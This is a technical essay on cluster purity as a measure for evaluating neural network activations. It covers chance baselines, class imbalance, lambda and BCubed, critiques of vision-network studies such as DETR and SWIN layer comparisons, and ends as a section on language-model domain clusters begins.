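Shuffling also keeps the cluster sizes fixed, an assumption that Gates and Ahn (2017) question in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*. K-means fixes the number of clusters, but their sizes can vary considerably between runs. Gates and Ahn worked out alternative baselines for two other measures of agreement, including one that treats every partition with the same number of clusters as equally likely. They found that the choice of baseline could change which clusterings ranked as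 most similar. Fixed sizes seem reasonable for a single partition, since the question is whether these particular clusters match the labels better than chance. They are harder to defend when comparing clustering methods, because the sizes are part of each method's output.

The problem is more serious when the points aren't independent. Suppose 1,000 activations come from 20 images, with 50 positions in each, and every image forms its own cluster because its positions share a background. All positions in an image have the same label, so purity is 1 however we label the images. If we estimate chance purity by shuffling the labels of individual positions, we get about 0.55, and the clusters seem to separate the categories well. Shuffling the labels of whole images gives the correct chance purity of 1, which equals the observed purity, so the result is no evidence that the clusters are related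 to the categories.

### The Polysemanticity Index

Interpretability researchers have also used random baselines for other scores. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) looked for channels of ResNet-50 that respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and car fronts. For each channel, they collected the 50 image patches that activated it most strongly and turned them into vectors with CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. They then used k-means to divide the vectors into two to five clusters.

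Gupta and Kumar's index multiplies three scores. One measures how well separated the clusters are, another how well they match the image labels, and the third how clearly the best text description for each cluster beats the second best. None of these is global purity, but the label score has the same weakness, since the labels of 50 patches from up to 200 classes can match a few clusters partly by luck. They therefore shuffle the cluster assignments 20 times and express the real score as a number of standard deviations above the shuffled average. They convert this to a value between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is chance level. They treat the other two scores similarly, each with its own baseline, so a channel at chance on all three gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125.

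In the last block of the network, a randomly chosen real channel had a higher index than a randomised one 98.7% of the time, compared with 93.4% when only the label score was used.

The baseline for separation is doubtful. Gupta and Kumar rotate all the vectors at random, but a rotation leaves the distances between points unchanged, so k-means should find equally good clusters before and after. Yet they report that the separation score perfectly distinguished real channels from randomised ones in the last block, which is hard to explain if the baseline works as described. The label baseline doesn't have this problem, because shuffling breaks the link between clusters and labels.

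Measuring purity in standard deviations above chance also has a drawback. With 100,000 independent points in two equal categories and two equal clusters, chance purity is about 0.501 and varies very little. A purity of 0.52 would then be almost 20 standard deviations above chance, although the clusters barely separate the categories. Analysts therefore also need to report the difference between the measured purity and chance purity.

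### Naming the clusters before scoring

Naming the clusters with one set of points and testing the names on another lowers the chance score to the share of points in the largest category, or below. The analyst divides the activations into two sets, clusters the first, and names each cluster after its most common category. The analyst then assigns each point in the second set to the cluster with the nearest centre. The score is the share of these points whose category matches their cluster's name. With two equally common categories and random labels, the expected score is 0.5, whether there are two clusters or 500.

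De Vries and colleagues describe purity in similar terms, as labelling an unseen document with the majority category of its nearest cluster. The usual formula doesn't do this, because it has no unseen documents, and *HuBERT* does so only in part. The researchers fitted k-means on training recordings but named the clusters using the same speech slices that they then scored, so the names could adapt to those slices even though the cluster centres couldn't.

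Held-out scores can fall when clusters become too small to name reliably. Suppose 70% of the points in a region are cars and the rest are buses, mixed at random. A large cluster there is named "car", which is correct for about 70% of new points. If each cluster contains a single point, ordinary purity is 1, but 70% of the clusters are named "car" and 30% "bus", so the names are correct for 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of new points.

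The method needs a rule for assigning new points to clusters. K-means and Gaussian mixtures have one, but hierarchical clustering doesn't, so the analyst has to add it. All points from one image or recording should go into the same set, or near-copies of the points used to name the clusters will end up among the test points.

When each point is its own cluster, held-out scoring measures the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new point the label of the closest known point. Such a classifier can do well even when categories form long, winding strips or dozens of scattered patches. A high held-out score with many clusters therefore shows that nearby activations tend to share a category, but not that the categories form a few compact groups.

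## What does class imbalance do to purity?

Class imbalance means that some categories have many more points than others. It raises purity without improving the clusters, because labeling every cluster with the largest category gives most points the correct label. If 90% of the points are vehicles, a layer that mixes vehicles and bicycles completely still has a purity of at least 0.90.

### The majority floor

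Tiffeau-Mayer (2026), in *External Clustering Validation by the Homogeneity-Parsimony Trade-off*, gives a short proof that global purity can never fall below the majority floor, the share of the largest category. Let M be the largest category. In any cluster Q, the most common category has at least as many points as M has there, because M is one of the categories counted:

largest |Q ∩ C| over all categories C ≥ |Q ∩ M|

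Now add this up over all the clusters. Every point of M is in exactly one cluster, so the right-hand sides add up to |M|. Dividing by N gives

global purity ≥ |M| / N

The proof doesn't depend on how the points are clustered, so the floor holds for k-means, random assignment and even a partition designed to score badly. Purity equals the floor when M is the most common category, or ties for it, in every cluster. This is always true when a single cluster contains all the points. A reported purity below the floor must come from a different formula or a mistake.

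Purity can therefore come close to 0, the lower bound listed in the Stanford NLP textbook, only if every category is a small part of the data. With J categories, the largest has at least 1/J of the points, so a purity below 0.05 requires more than 20 categories. The textbook's example has categories of 8, 5 and 4 points. Any partition of those 17 points has a purity of at least 8/17, or 0.47, and the example's purity of 0.71 is a little under halfway between that minimum and 1.

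### 900 vehicles and 100 bicycles

Suppose a layer produces 1,000 activations, 900 for motor vehicles and 100 for bicycles, so the floor is 0.90. The table gives the purity of four partitions. The last column rescales purity so that the floor becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

rescaled purity = (purity − floor) / (1 − floor)

| Partition | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Purity | Rescaled purity |
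|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster | 900 vehicles, 100 bicycles | none | 0.900 | 0 |
| Even mix | 500 vehicles, 50 bicycles | 400 vehicles, 50 bicycles | 0.900 | 0 |
| Bicycles concentrated | 600 vehicles, 5 bicycles | 300 vehicles, 95 bicycles | 0.900 | 0 |
| Mostly separated | 850 vehicles, 5 bicycles | 50 vehicles, 95 bicycles | 0.945 | 0.45 |

You can learn almost nothing from the even mix about which points are bicycles, yet its purity is only 0.045 lower than that of the mostly separated partition. The difference is easier to see if you rescale purity relative to a single cluster. With one cluster, 100 points don't match their cluster's name. In the mostly separated partition, 55 don't, which is 45% fewer errors.

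When the two categories are equally common, the floor is 0.50, so a purity of 0.90 gives a rescaled purity of (0.90 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.80. For the vehicles and bicycles, a rescaled purity of 0.80 requires a purity of 0.98.

Rescaling can't change which of two partitions of the same points scores higher, because it subtracts the same number from both scores and divides both results by a common number. Rescaling helps when comparing datasets with different floors, but it doesn't correct for chance purity.

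### Goodman and Kruskal's lambda

Rescaled purity is the same as lambda, a measure that statisticians have used since the 1950s to describe how well one classification predicts another. Goodman and Kruskal (1979), in *Measures of Association for Cross Classifications*, a reprint of papers that began in 1954, define it with a guessing game and credit the idea to earlier work by Guttman. Someone picks a point at random, and a player guesses its category. Without further information, the player should always guess the largest category, and is wrong with probability 1 − floor. Purity is the accuracy of the best guess from the cluster, so a player who knows the cluster is wrong with probability 1 − purity. Lambda is the share of errors that knowing the cluster removes:

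lambda = [(1 − floor) − (1 − purity)] / (1 − floor) = (purity − floor) / (1 − floor)

One of Goodman and Kruskal's examples uses the eye and hair colours of 6,800 men. If we treat the three eye colour groups as clusters and the four hair colours as categories, purity is 3,593/6,800, or 0.53. The floor is 0.42, the share of men with fair hair, and lambda is 0.19. Fair hair is the most common colour among blue-eyed men, and brown hair is the most common in the other two groups. All 1,223 black-haired men and all 116 red-haired men therefore count as errors.

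Lambda can be 0 even when the clusters and categories are related. In the partition with concentrated bicycles, cluster 2 has 95% of the bicycles but only a third of the vehicles. Knowing the cluster still never changes the best guess, because vehicles outnumber bicycles in both clusters. Goodman and Kruskal don't regard this as a defect, since they designed lambda to measure only improvement in prediction. A rescaled purity of 0 therefore doesn't show that a layer ignores the rare category.

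Lambda also depends on how common each group is. Goodman and Kruskal give the example of two hospitals. In each, about 95% of treated patients and 25% of untreated patients survive, but the first hospital treats 88% of its patients and the second treats 44%. As a result, lambda for predicting survival from treatment is 0.46 in the first and 0.64 in the second. To remove this effect, they recalculate lambda as if each hospital had treated half its patients, which gives 0.63 for both.

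A paper's use of the name is also worth checking. *Adapting the Right Measures for K-means Clustering* (Wu, Xiong and Chen, 2009) lists a "Goodman-Kruskal coefficient" that is 1 − purity, with no correction for the floor.

### How a rare category disappears

If a category makes up 1% of the points and is not the most common category in any cluster, its absence lowers purity by at most 0.01. With a fixed number of clusters, failing to give a rare category its own cluster can even raise purity, because that cluster can be used to divide a larger group instead.

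Wu and colleagues show this with 50 documents in five classes of size 30, 10, 6, 2 and 2. One partition has five clusters of ten documents each. Three of them divide up the largest class, one contains the class of ten, and the last mixes the three smallest classes. Neither of the two-document classes is the most common in any cluster. In the other partition, every class is the most common in one cluster, but five documents are in clusters where another class is the most common.

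The table below adds three scores that we can calculate from their counts. To get the category average, we find the share of each category's points that are in clusters named after that category, then average those shares over the categories.

| Score | Equal-sized clusters | Clusters that follow the classes |
|---|---|---|
| Purity | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Rescaled purity | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Inverse purity | 0.60 | 0.90 |
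| Category average | 0.60 | 0.94 |

The partition that loses two of the five classes has higher purity, even after rescaling. Inverse purity reverses the order, but only because that partition splits the largest class across three clusters. The missing classes directly affect the category average.

K-means makes this problem more likely because it tends to produce clusters of similar size. It minimises the total squared distance from points to their cluster centres, so dividing a large, spread-out category often reduces the total more than separating a small category nearby. Wu and colleagues measured this on 8,580 sports documents in seven classes. The standard deviation of the class sizes was 1.02 times their average, but the ratio was only 0.42 for the seven k-means clusters. They conclude that purity is unsuitable for evaluating k-means on imbalanced data.

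### Balanced sampling, category averages and tables

Balanced sampling means drawing the same number of points from each category before clustering. This tests how well the procedure would separate the categories if they were equally common. It makes the floor on purity 1/J for every dataset with J categories, but also changes which clusters form.

Suppose the 900 vehicles lie evenly along a line from 0 to 10, and all 100 bicycles are at 13. With two clusters, k-means cuts the line at about 6.1. One cluster has 549 vehicles, and the other has 351 vehicles and all the bicycles, so purity is 0.90. If the analyst keeps only 100 evenly spaced vehicles, the cut moves to about 8.3. One cluster then has 83 vehicles, and the other has 17 vehicles and the 100 bicycles, so purity is 0.915 and its floor is 0.50.

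Part of that result comes from the new position of the cut. To see how much, we can keep the original clusters and count each bicycle nine times, so that both categories have equal weight. The weighted purity is 0.805, compared with 0.915 after balanced sampling. The layer is the same in both cases, but k-means separates the bicycles better when the sample contains fewer vehicles.

Results on real data also depend on balance. *CellBRF* (2023) describes a method that balances the sizes of cell groups while selecting features for clustering. On 12 imbalanced datasets, reducing the large groups gave better clusters on average than enlarging the rare ones, although enlarging the rare ones seemed to matter more in the most imbalanced datasets. *Representation learning enables robust single cell phenotyping in whole slide liquid biopsy imaging* (2025) varied the ratio of common to rare cells from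 0.5 to 10 and clustered the cells at each ratio. Testing several ratios is more informative than testing one balanced sample because it can show how rare a category has to be before clustering no longer separates it.

Balanced sampling also discards data, in this case 800 of the 900 vehicles. The smaller sample raises chance purity if the number of clusters stays the same. Analysts can repeat the draw several times to see how much the result depends on which vehicles they keep.

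A category average keeps the original clusters and gives every category the same weight, so it measures how well those clusters capture a typical category, including the rare ones. The result depends on how the analyst names the clusters. When ordinary counts determine the names, the partition with concentrated bicycles has two "vehicle" clusters, and the average is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.50. When each bicycle counts nine times, cluster 2 becomes the "bicycle" cluster and the average is 0.81. Naming by ordinary counts therefore shows whether bicycles dominate a cluster, while naming by weighted counts shows whether the clusters carry information about bicycles. A baseline from shuffled labels has to use the same naming method and weights.

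Averaging over points can give a very different score from averaging over categories. *Deep single-cell RNA-seq data clustering with graph prototypical contrastive learning* (2023) reports both averages for 1,500 simulated cells in six categories of unequal size. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of a cluster that belongs to its assigned category with the share of that category the cluster captures. The second-best method scored 0.88 over points and 0.81 over categories, while the best method scored above 0.99 on both.

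An average can still hide which category fails, so the best way to find out is a table of each category's results. In the mostly separated partition, 94% of the vehicles and 95% of the bicycles are in clusters with the right name. The counts also show that only 95 of the 145 points in the "bicycle" cluster are bicycles, a weakness the category average of 0.95 doesn't reveal. *DR-GEM enables self-supervised machine learning for single-cell embeddings and annotations* (2026) combines several of these approaches by reporting standard clustering scores beside versions that weight every category equally, and separately measuring how many of the rare cells the method finds.

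### Should points or categories count equally?

Purity weights points equally, so a misplaced bicycle lowers the score as much as a misplaced vehicle. Researchers disagree about whether that is right. In *On metrics for subpopulation detection in single-cell and spatial omics data*, Luo, Germain and colleagues (2025) describe three defensible positions: a score may ignore category size, penalise errors more in large categories, or penalise them more in small ones. They argue that the choice depends on the research question. An analyst who wants to know how often the clusters are right on typical inputs has good reason to weight points equally. One who claims that a layer separates a list of concepts should weight the concepts equally, since the number of images per concept often reflects only how someone collected the data.

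Scores based on pairs of points favour large categories even more than purity does. The 900 vehicles form about 82 times as many pairs as the 100 bicycles, although there are only nine times as many vehicles. *Benchmarking computational methods for single-cell chromatin data analysis* (2024) therefore adds a version of one such score, the adjusted Rand index, that gives every cluster and category equal weight, because biologists often care most about rare cell types.

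Correcting for chance can work against rare categories. Luo and colleagues explain that the usual correction lowers the score more for small categories, on the assumption that success on them is more likely to be luck. They doubt this is always fair, because common dimension-reduction methods keep the largest sources of variation and so already make rare groups harder to find. The same concern applies to activations when an analyst keeps only the directions in which the points vary most.

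De Souto, Coelho and colleagues (2012), in *A Comparison of External Clustering Evaluation Indices in the Context of Imbalanced Data Sets*, favour giving small categories more weight. They tested seven scores and concluded that only their own, a Rand index normalised by class size, handled imbalance properly. Standard BCubed, which measures how well each point's cluster matches its category and averages the results over all points, was among those that failed.

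Moreno and Dias (2015), in *Adapted B-CUBED Metrics to Unbalanced Datasets*, tried to repair it. BCubed precision is the average share of a point's cluster that has the same category as the point, and BCubed recall is the average share of its category that is in the same cluster. Their version squares the recall and gives precision 90% of the weight:

1 / score = 0.9 / precision + 0.1 / recall²

They tested the adapted version of BCubed on two partitions, each with one misplaced document. The document came from the largest class in the first partition and from a small class in the second. They consider the first error less serious. Purity was 0.96 for both partitions. Standard BCubed scored the first partition lower than the second, 0.93 against 0.94, while the adapted version scored it higher, 0.95 against 0.93.

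The adapted score worked less well on real search results. Moreno and Dias compared three clustering algorithms with random partitions that put almost all documents in one cluster and a single document in each of the others. On one of the three collections, the random partitions scored between 0.60 and 0.61, higher than all three algorithms, which scored from 0.23 to just under 0.60.

This is probably because BCubed precision also has a minimum, the sum of the squared category shares, which is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 for the vehicles and bicycles. Putting all 1,000 points in one cluster therefore gives an adapted score of 0.84, compared with 0.91 for the mostly separated partition.

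## What has purity shown about vision networks?

Purity is highest in the last layers of the image classifiers that researchers have scored, but in two object detectors it peaks earlier and then falls. Mikriukov and colleagues found both patterns when they used global purity to compare 17 layers of six vision networks. The fall is harder to interpret than the rise, because one of the detectors cannot recognise objects without the layer that has the lowest score.

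### Fitting a vector to each image

The points in this study are the local concept embeddings (LoCEs) described earlier, each a list of channel weights that picks out one kind of object in one image. To test a set of weights, the fitting procedure enlarges the weighted sum of the channels to a 100 by 100 grid and converts each cell's value z to 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which lies between 0 and 1. Good weights give values near 1 inside the object's outline and near 0 outside it.

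Let m be a cell's value, and let c be 1 inside the outline and 0 outside. The procedure measures agreement by averaging this quantity over all cells:

α × m × c + (1 − α) × (1 − m) × (1 − c)

Here α is the share of the grid outside the object. If the object covers 10% of the image, α is 0.9, and the object and the background carry equal weight in total, since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. Without this correction, the procedure could do well on small objects by marking everything as background. (The paper calls the formula a loss to minimise, but it rises with agreement, so the procedure must in fact maximise it.)

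An optimiser adjusts the weights in 50 rounds, starting from zero. The fit fails if the fitted area doesn't overlap the object at all. In one layer of the detector DETR, the fit failed for 97% of images when all weights started at one, and for about 1% when they started at zero. In the earliest tested layer of SWIN, a classifier, 97% of fits failed even from zero, so Mikriukov and colleagues compared only two of SWIN's later layers.

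They then grouped the vectors with Ward's method, a form of hierarchical clustering. At each step, it merges the two clusters whose merger least increases the sum of squared distances between points and their cluster centres. Merging clusters of n₁ and n₂ points whose centres are a distance d apart adds n₁n₂d²/(n₁ + n₂) to this sum. Like k-means, the method tends to produce compact clusters.

### Six networks, two datasets

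Four of the networks, MobileNetV3, EfficientNet, ViT and SWIN, are classifiers trained on ImageNet, whose photographs mostly show one main object. YOLOv5 and DETR are detectors, which locate and label the objects in a scene. They were trained on MS COCO, whose photographs are more cluttered. For each network except SWIN, Mikriukov and colleagues chose a middle layer, a deep layer and a last layer. The last layer they chose for DETR is the end of its encoder, which processes the image. They left out the decoder, which turns the encoder's output into detections, because the decoder's activations don't correspond to positions in the image.

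The test images came from the validation sets of MS COCO, with 19 categories of people, vehicles and animals, and PASCAL VOC, with 20 categories. The purity figures below are averages over 50 random samples of embeddings. Each cell lists values for the middle, deep and last layers, in that order. The final column contains a retrieval score, explained below.

| Network | Purity, COCO | Purity, VOC | Retrieval, COCO |
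|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 0.26, 0.26, 0.30 | 0.25, 0.27, 0.38 | 0.24, 0.25, 0.31 |
| EfficientNet | 0.27, 0.37, 0.47 | 0.28, 0.44, 0.60 | 0.27, 0.38, 0.52 |
| ViT | 0.25, 0.33, 0.45 | 0.26, 0.41, 0.63 | 0.22, 0.32, 0.47 |
| SWIN | –, 0.46, 0.61 | –, 0.55, 0.72 | –, 0.47, 0.60 |
| YOLOv5 | 0.35, 0.43, 0.31 | 0.43, 0.56, 0.41 | 0.41, 0.51, 0.40 |
| DETR | 0.40, 0.48, 0.22 | 0.52, 0.68, 0.30 | 0.46, 0.59, 0.28 |

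Purity peaks in the last layer for all four classifiers on both datasets, and in the deep layer for both detectors. The standard deviation over the 50 samples was at most 0.03, so SWIN's rise from 0.46 to 0.61 and DETR's fall from 0.48 to 0.22 are far too large to come from the choice of images. That standard deviation does not measure how much the scores would change if the same networks were retrained. The contrast between classifiers and detectors is also based on only two detectors, which differ from the classifiers in their training images as well as their task.

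A layer can have high purity even if its embeddings are sensitive to noise. When Mikriukov and colleagues added faint noise to the images, with a standard deviation of 1% of the maximum pixel value, the average correlation between the new and original embeddings was at least 0.91 in every layer but one. The exception, at 0.79, was SWIN's last layer, which has the highest purity in the table.

### Checking purity against retrieval

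The retrieval score is calculated without clustering. For each of their 3,212 COCO embeddings, Mikriukov and colleagues ranked the others by distance and checked the nearest 40. At each result in the same category, they computed the share of results so far that were correct. They averaged these shares for each embedding, then averaged across all embeddings. For example, if only the first, second and fourth results are correct, the score for that embedding is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3, or 0.92.

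In each network, the retrieval and purity scores are best at the same layer. This is good evidence that the pattern across layers doesn't come from how the researchers chose their clusters. Both scores use the same embeddings, though, so a problem with the fitting would affect both.

The two scores agree less well about which network is best, and the ranking depends on how many neighbours we count. With the nearest five embeddings, DETR's best layer scores 0.73 and SWIN's 0.70. With the nearest 40, DETR drops to 0.59 and SWIN to 0.60. SWIN has a larger lead in purity, at 0.61 to 0.48. DETR seems to form small groups of similar objects that don't join into large clusters of one category. Such groups do little to raise purity when it is measured with about 18 clusters.

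An overall score can also rise while the score for one category falls. Between SWIN's deep and last layers, the five-neighbour score rose from 0.55 to 0.74 for animals but fell from 0.80 to 0.76 for people. People are also easier to retrieve by chance, because they account for 500 of the 3,212 embeddings, while the ten animal categories average 109 each.

Mikriukov and colleagues looked for categories that are hard to tell apart by dividing the shortest distance from a category to any other by the average distance within the category. Across the six networks, trucks scored between 0.04 and 0.12, cars between 0.05 and 0.14, and zebras between 0.36 and 0.78. In the mixed clusters, the researchers found that "truck" covered vans, pickups and articulated lorries, and that annotators had labelled some identical image regions as both car and truck. Two identical outlines in one image give nearly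 identical embeddings, so one such error can bring the shortest distance close to zero. The low values for cars and trucks are therefore weak evidence that the networks confuse them in general. A few double labels would have much less effect on purity, which counts every point.

### Why DETR's score falls in its last layer

DETR's drop in purity from 0.48 to 0.22 looks like a loss of information about categories. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest that connections pass results from the earlier encoder blocks straight to the decoder, so the later blocks can specialise. They note that adding more blocks brought diminishing returns in the original DETR experiments. But in DETR's published design, the decoder receives encoder output only from the last block, so everything it uses to tell a car from a bus has to pass through the layer with a purity of 0.22. The explanation fits YOLOv5 better, since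 its branches carry results from different depths to separate detection stages.

The study's own segmentation results suggest another explanation. Besides fitting a vector to each image, Mikriukov and colleagues used an older method, Net2Vec, to fit a single vector to all the images of a category. They measured how well the area this vector marked matched the outlines by dividing the overlap by the total area that either covered.

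| Vector used on DETR | Deep layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to each image | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Fitted to the whole category | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Average of the single-image vectors | 0.45 | 0.31 |

In the last layer, one set of weights works slightly better for a whole category than it did in the deep layer, but the average of the vectors fitted to single images works much worse. The likely explanation is that many different weights can pick out the object in a given image, and in the last layer the procedure finds different ones for different images. This would scatter the embeddings and lower purity, even though one set of weights can work for the whole category.

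This comparison is limited because the overlap score tests whether a vector separates cars from their backgrounds, so a vector that also responds to trucks could score well. Still, the comparison and DETR's design together make a loss of category information an unlikely explanation. The purity of these embeddings measures how similar the separately fitted weights are, which is narrower than measuring whether the layer distinguishes the categories.

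### When labels help to choose the clusters

Ward's method produces a tree of clusters, and Mikriukov and colleagues used the category labels to decide where to cut it. Starting with the cluster that contains everything, they kept a cluster whole if its purity was above 0.8 or if it held less than 5% of the sample. Otherwise they split it and checked the two parts in the same way. So the labels helped to choose the partition that they were later used to score.

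This could make purity too high or too low, depending on the alternative it is compared with. If the researchers had ignored the 0.8 limit and split every cluster until it was below 5%, purity would have been the same or higher, since splitting never lowers it. The difference can't be large, because fewer than 20% of the points in a cluster kept for its purity belong to other categories. If such clusters hold half the sample, stopping early lowers purity by less than 0.10.

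Purity would usually have been lower if the researchers had cut the tree into the same number of clusters without using the labels. Suppose the first split separates 40 cars from a mixture of 30 buses and 30 trucks. The rule keeps the cars together and splits the mixture. If this separates the buses from the trucks, the three clusters have a purity of 1. A cut based only on distance might split the cars instead, if images of near and distant cars are further apart than images of buses and trucks. The three clusters would then have a purity of (40 + 30)/100 = 0.70.

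The advantage is greatest in layers that already have some nearly pure clusters. In a poor layer, hardly any cluster reaches 0.8, so the labels rarely affect the partition. The rule therefore probably exaggerates the difference between good and poor layers, compared with a label-free cut into the same number of clusters. The retrieval scores show that the layers would keep the same order under a label-free cut, but the gaps between them might change in size.

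The reported numbers of clusters don't fit the rule as printed. Suppose the 19 COCO categories are equally common, at 5.3% of the points each. A cluster with a purity above 0.8 can then hold at most 6.6% of the sample, and every other cluster must hold less than 5%. DETR's last layer had 17.3 clusters on average. For so few clusters to cover all the points, more than eight would have to hold over 5% each, and so be more than 80% pure. Global purity would then be at least 0.45, about twice the reported 0.22. The paper's prose describes a slightly different rule, in which splitting stops when a further split would produce clusters below 5%. If this means that splitting stops when both parts would be below 5%, mixed clusters can hold almost 10% of the sample, and the reported figures are possible.

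### Is PASCAL VOC easier than MS COCO?

VOC has higher purity than COCO in 16 of the 17 layers. Mikriukov and colleagues attribute this to VOC having simpler scenes and fewer categories. But their VOC partitions also have more clusters, about 25 on average compared with about 18 for COCO.

How much the extra clusters contribute by chance depends on the number of points in each sample, which the study doesn't state. In two other experiments, the researchers drew 50 embeddings per category, or 950 for COCO. If they did the same here, chance purity would be about 0.12 for both COCO, with 18 equal clusters, and VOC, with 1,000 points in 25 clusters, because VOC's smaller clusters and additional category have only a small effect. Chance would then explain almost none of the difference between the datasets.

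Smaller samples would raise both baselines. With 20 embeddings per category, chance purity on COCO would be about 0.15. If each run had used all 3,212 embeddings, purity could not have fallen below 0.16, the share of embeddings that represent people. Under any of these assumptions, SWIN's 0.61 is far above chance, while DETR's 0.22 is only a little above it. A proper baseline would also require repeating the choice of clusters after shuffling the labels, since the labels influence that choice.

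Extra clusters can also raise purity by separating real groups. On COCO, 18 clusters can't give each of 19 equally common categories its own cluster, so purity could reach at most 0.95 even in a perfect layer. On VOC, 25 clusters are enough for all 20 categories and a few subdivisions. In layers with little structure, the additional clusters made almost no difference, and ViT's middle layer scored 0.25 on COCO and 0.26 on VOC. The large gaps appear in layers that separate categories well, where additional clusters could help most. DETR's deep layer, for example, scored 0.48 on COCO and 0.68 on VOC.

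We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much easier VOC is. Cutting both trees into 20 clusters would remove one difference, but the categories would still differ. VOC includes household objects such as bottles and sofas, while the COCO selection has more kinds of animals. A fairer test would use only the categories the datasets share, with equal numbers of embeddings from each.

### HOLE and the sudden appearance of categories

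Using labels to choose clusters has a stronger effect in HOLE, Athreya and Rosen's visualisation method. HOLE links images whose activations are within a certain distance of each other and tracks the groups as that distance grows. This produces the same groups as hierarchical clustering by nearest points. For each layer, it then picks the distance with the highest combined score, which gives purity a weight of 0.7 and inverse purity 0.3.

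In the test on 200 photographs described earlier, inverse purity rose from 0.05 in the first layer to 0.87 in the last, while purity stayed high. The network was a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and the photographs came from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. Inverse purity was still near 0.05 in the middle layers and rose almost entirely near the end, reaching 0.77 in layer 10, the second-to-last. Athreya and Rosen conclude that inverse purity shows where in the network the categories come together.

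The last layers do allow a much better grouping than the first, but the selection score may make the jump look more sudden than it is. With every image in its own cluster, purity is 1 and inverse purity is 10/200 = 0.05, so the combined score is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.715. A grouping in which both scores are 0.70 gets only 0.70, so HOLE will choose the single-image clusters instead. The groupings could therefore improve steadily from one block to the next while the reported inverse purity stays at 0.05, until a block's best grouping scores above 0.715.

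With equal weights, the single images would score 0.525, and the grouping at 0.70 would score higher. Purity also stays so high throughout because it has the larger weight and HOLE can always get perfect purity by leaving the images ungrouped. To find out how gradual the change is, an analyst could cut every layer's tree into the same number of clusters, or plot both scores over the full range of distances.

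Athreya and Rosen also used HOLE to study compression by storing the weights of the network's linear layers as 8-bit integers. Accuracy fell from 96% to 94%. Inverse purity fell from 0.71 to 0.61 in layer 10 and from 0.85 to 0.80 in layer 11, while purity stayed high. They interpret this as damage to the network's internal organisation that barely shows in its accuracy. The evidence is thin, because they report different inverse purities for the uncompressed network elsewhere in the paper, 0.77 in layer 10 and 0.87 in layer 11, and both sets are averages over three samples. The two layer 10 values differ by 0.06, which is more than half of the drop reported after compression.

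### Purity in overlapping groups

In *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations*, Purvine, Brown and colleagues (2022) used a different kind of purity to compare layers. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 and recorded its activations at individual positions in the image. For each layer, they built a mapper graph, which summarises the shape of a cloud of points as a network of linked groups.

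The procedure groups the activations into 40 overlapping ranges of vector length. It then clusters the activations within each range and draws each cluster as a node. Because the ranges overlap, an activation can belong to several nodes, and a line joins any two nodes that share activations. In the last layer, the graph had a centre where the categories were mixed and branches that each contained mostly one category. The branches gradually disappeared in earlier layers.

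Purvine and colleagues defined the purity of a node as 1 divided by the number of categories in it. An activation's purity is the average over the nodes that contain it, and a category's purity is the average over its activations. These scores generally rose with depth between layers 4 and 16, but no category reached 0.6 in any layer.

That 0.6 isn't comparable with SWIN's 0.61. Under this definition, a node with 99 deer and one frog has a purity of 1/2, the same as a node with 50 of each, whereas ordinary cluster purity would be 0.99 and 0.50. One stray activation can halve a node's score, so large nodes are at a disadvantage. Node size may also change with depth, because the researchers set the clustering distance separately for each layer. If deeper layers have smaller nodes, those nodes will contain fewer categories partly by chance.

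The graphs use the network's training images, which also favours the last layer. Neural collapse, described earlier, pulls training images of the same category together in that layer, but new images may not cluster as tightly. Purvine and colleagues did find similar branches in the last layers of four networks using ten ImageNet categories, but they judged these graphs by eye. Branches also appeared when they used only background positions, so the graphs don't necessarily show that the network separates the objects themselves.

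### Predicting robustness

Earlier researchers used purity to predict how a network would behave on corrupted images. In *Estimating the Robustness of Classification Models*, Ho, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021) studied 12 ImageNet classifiers, from AlexNet (2012) to two transformers. They ran k-means on the activations that feed each network's final step, using the original images, and divided the purity of the clusters by the network's accuracy. They then tested the networks on images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog and blur, each at five strengths. They measured robustness as accuracy on the corrupted images divided by accuracy on the originals.

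AlexNet had a purity of 0.18 and an accuracy of 0.56, so its ratio of purity to accuracy was 0.33. Its robustness was 0.36. DeiT-S, the larger transformer, had a ratio of 0.87 and a robustness of 0.71. Across the 12 networks, a straight-line fit on the ratio explained 83% of the variation in robustness. A simpler indicator, based on how much the distances within and between categories overlap, explained only 27%.

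Accuracy is a more demanding baseline, since more accurate networks tend to be more robust anyway. In the published figures for the same 12 networks, accuracy on undamaged images alone explains about 71% of the variation in robustness. Purity alone explains about 83%, so dividing it by accuracy adds nothing. Purity seems to add some information beyond accuracy, but 12 networks are too few to say how much, particularly when AlexNet and two other old designs are at the bottom on every measure.

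Ho and colleagues raised the figure to 87% by multiplying the k-means purity by the purity from a second algorithm, which chooses its own number of clusters. The second purity score is harder to trust. For the network DenseNet121, it was 0.81, but a one-to-one matching of clusters with categories labelled only 17% of the images correctly. We would expect such a gap if the algorithm had split the categories into many small clusters. The combined indicator was less successful with adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to make a network fail, explaining at most 66% of the variation in robustness to one attack and 44% for another.

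## What has purity shown about language models?

Purity scores show that language models group text by its source, such as film subtitles or legislation, even though no one trained them on source labels. The scores are less reliable for deciding which model or layer separates the sources best. In the best-known experiment, GPT-2's purity with five clusters was 0.70 or 0.38, depending on one preprocessing step.

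### Sentences from five sources

Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, took 2,000 English sentences from each of five sources, which they called domains: subtitles, documents from the European Medicines Agency, European Union legislation, translations of the Koran, and software manuals. They represented each sentence by the average of its tokens' last-layer activations and fitted Gaussian mixtures with 5, 10 and 15 clusters to these averages. They then computed purity in the usual way.

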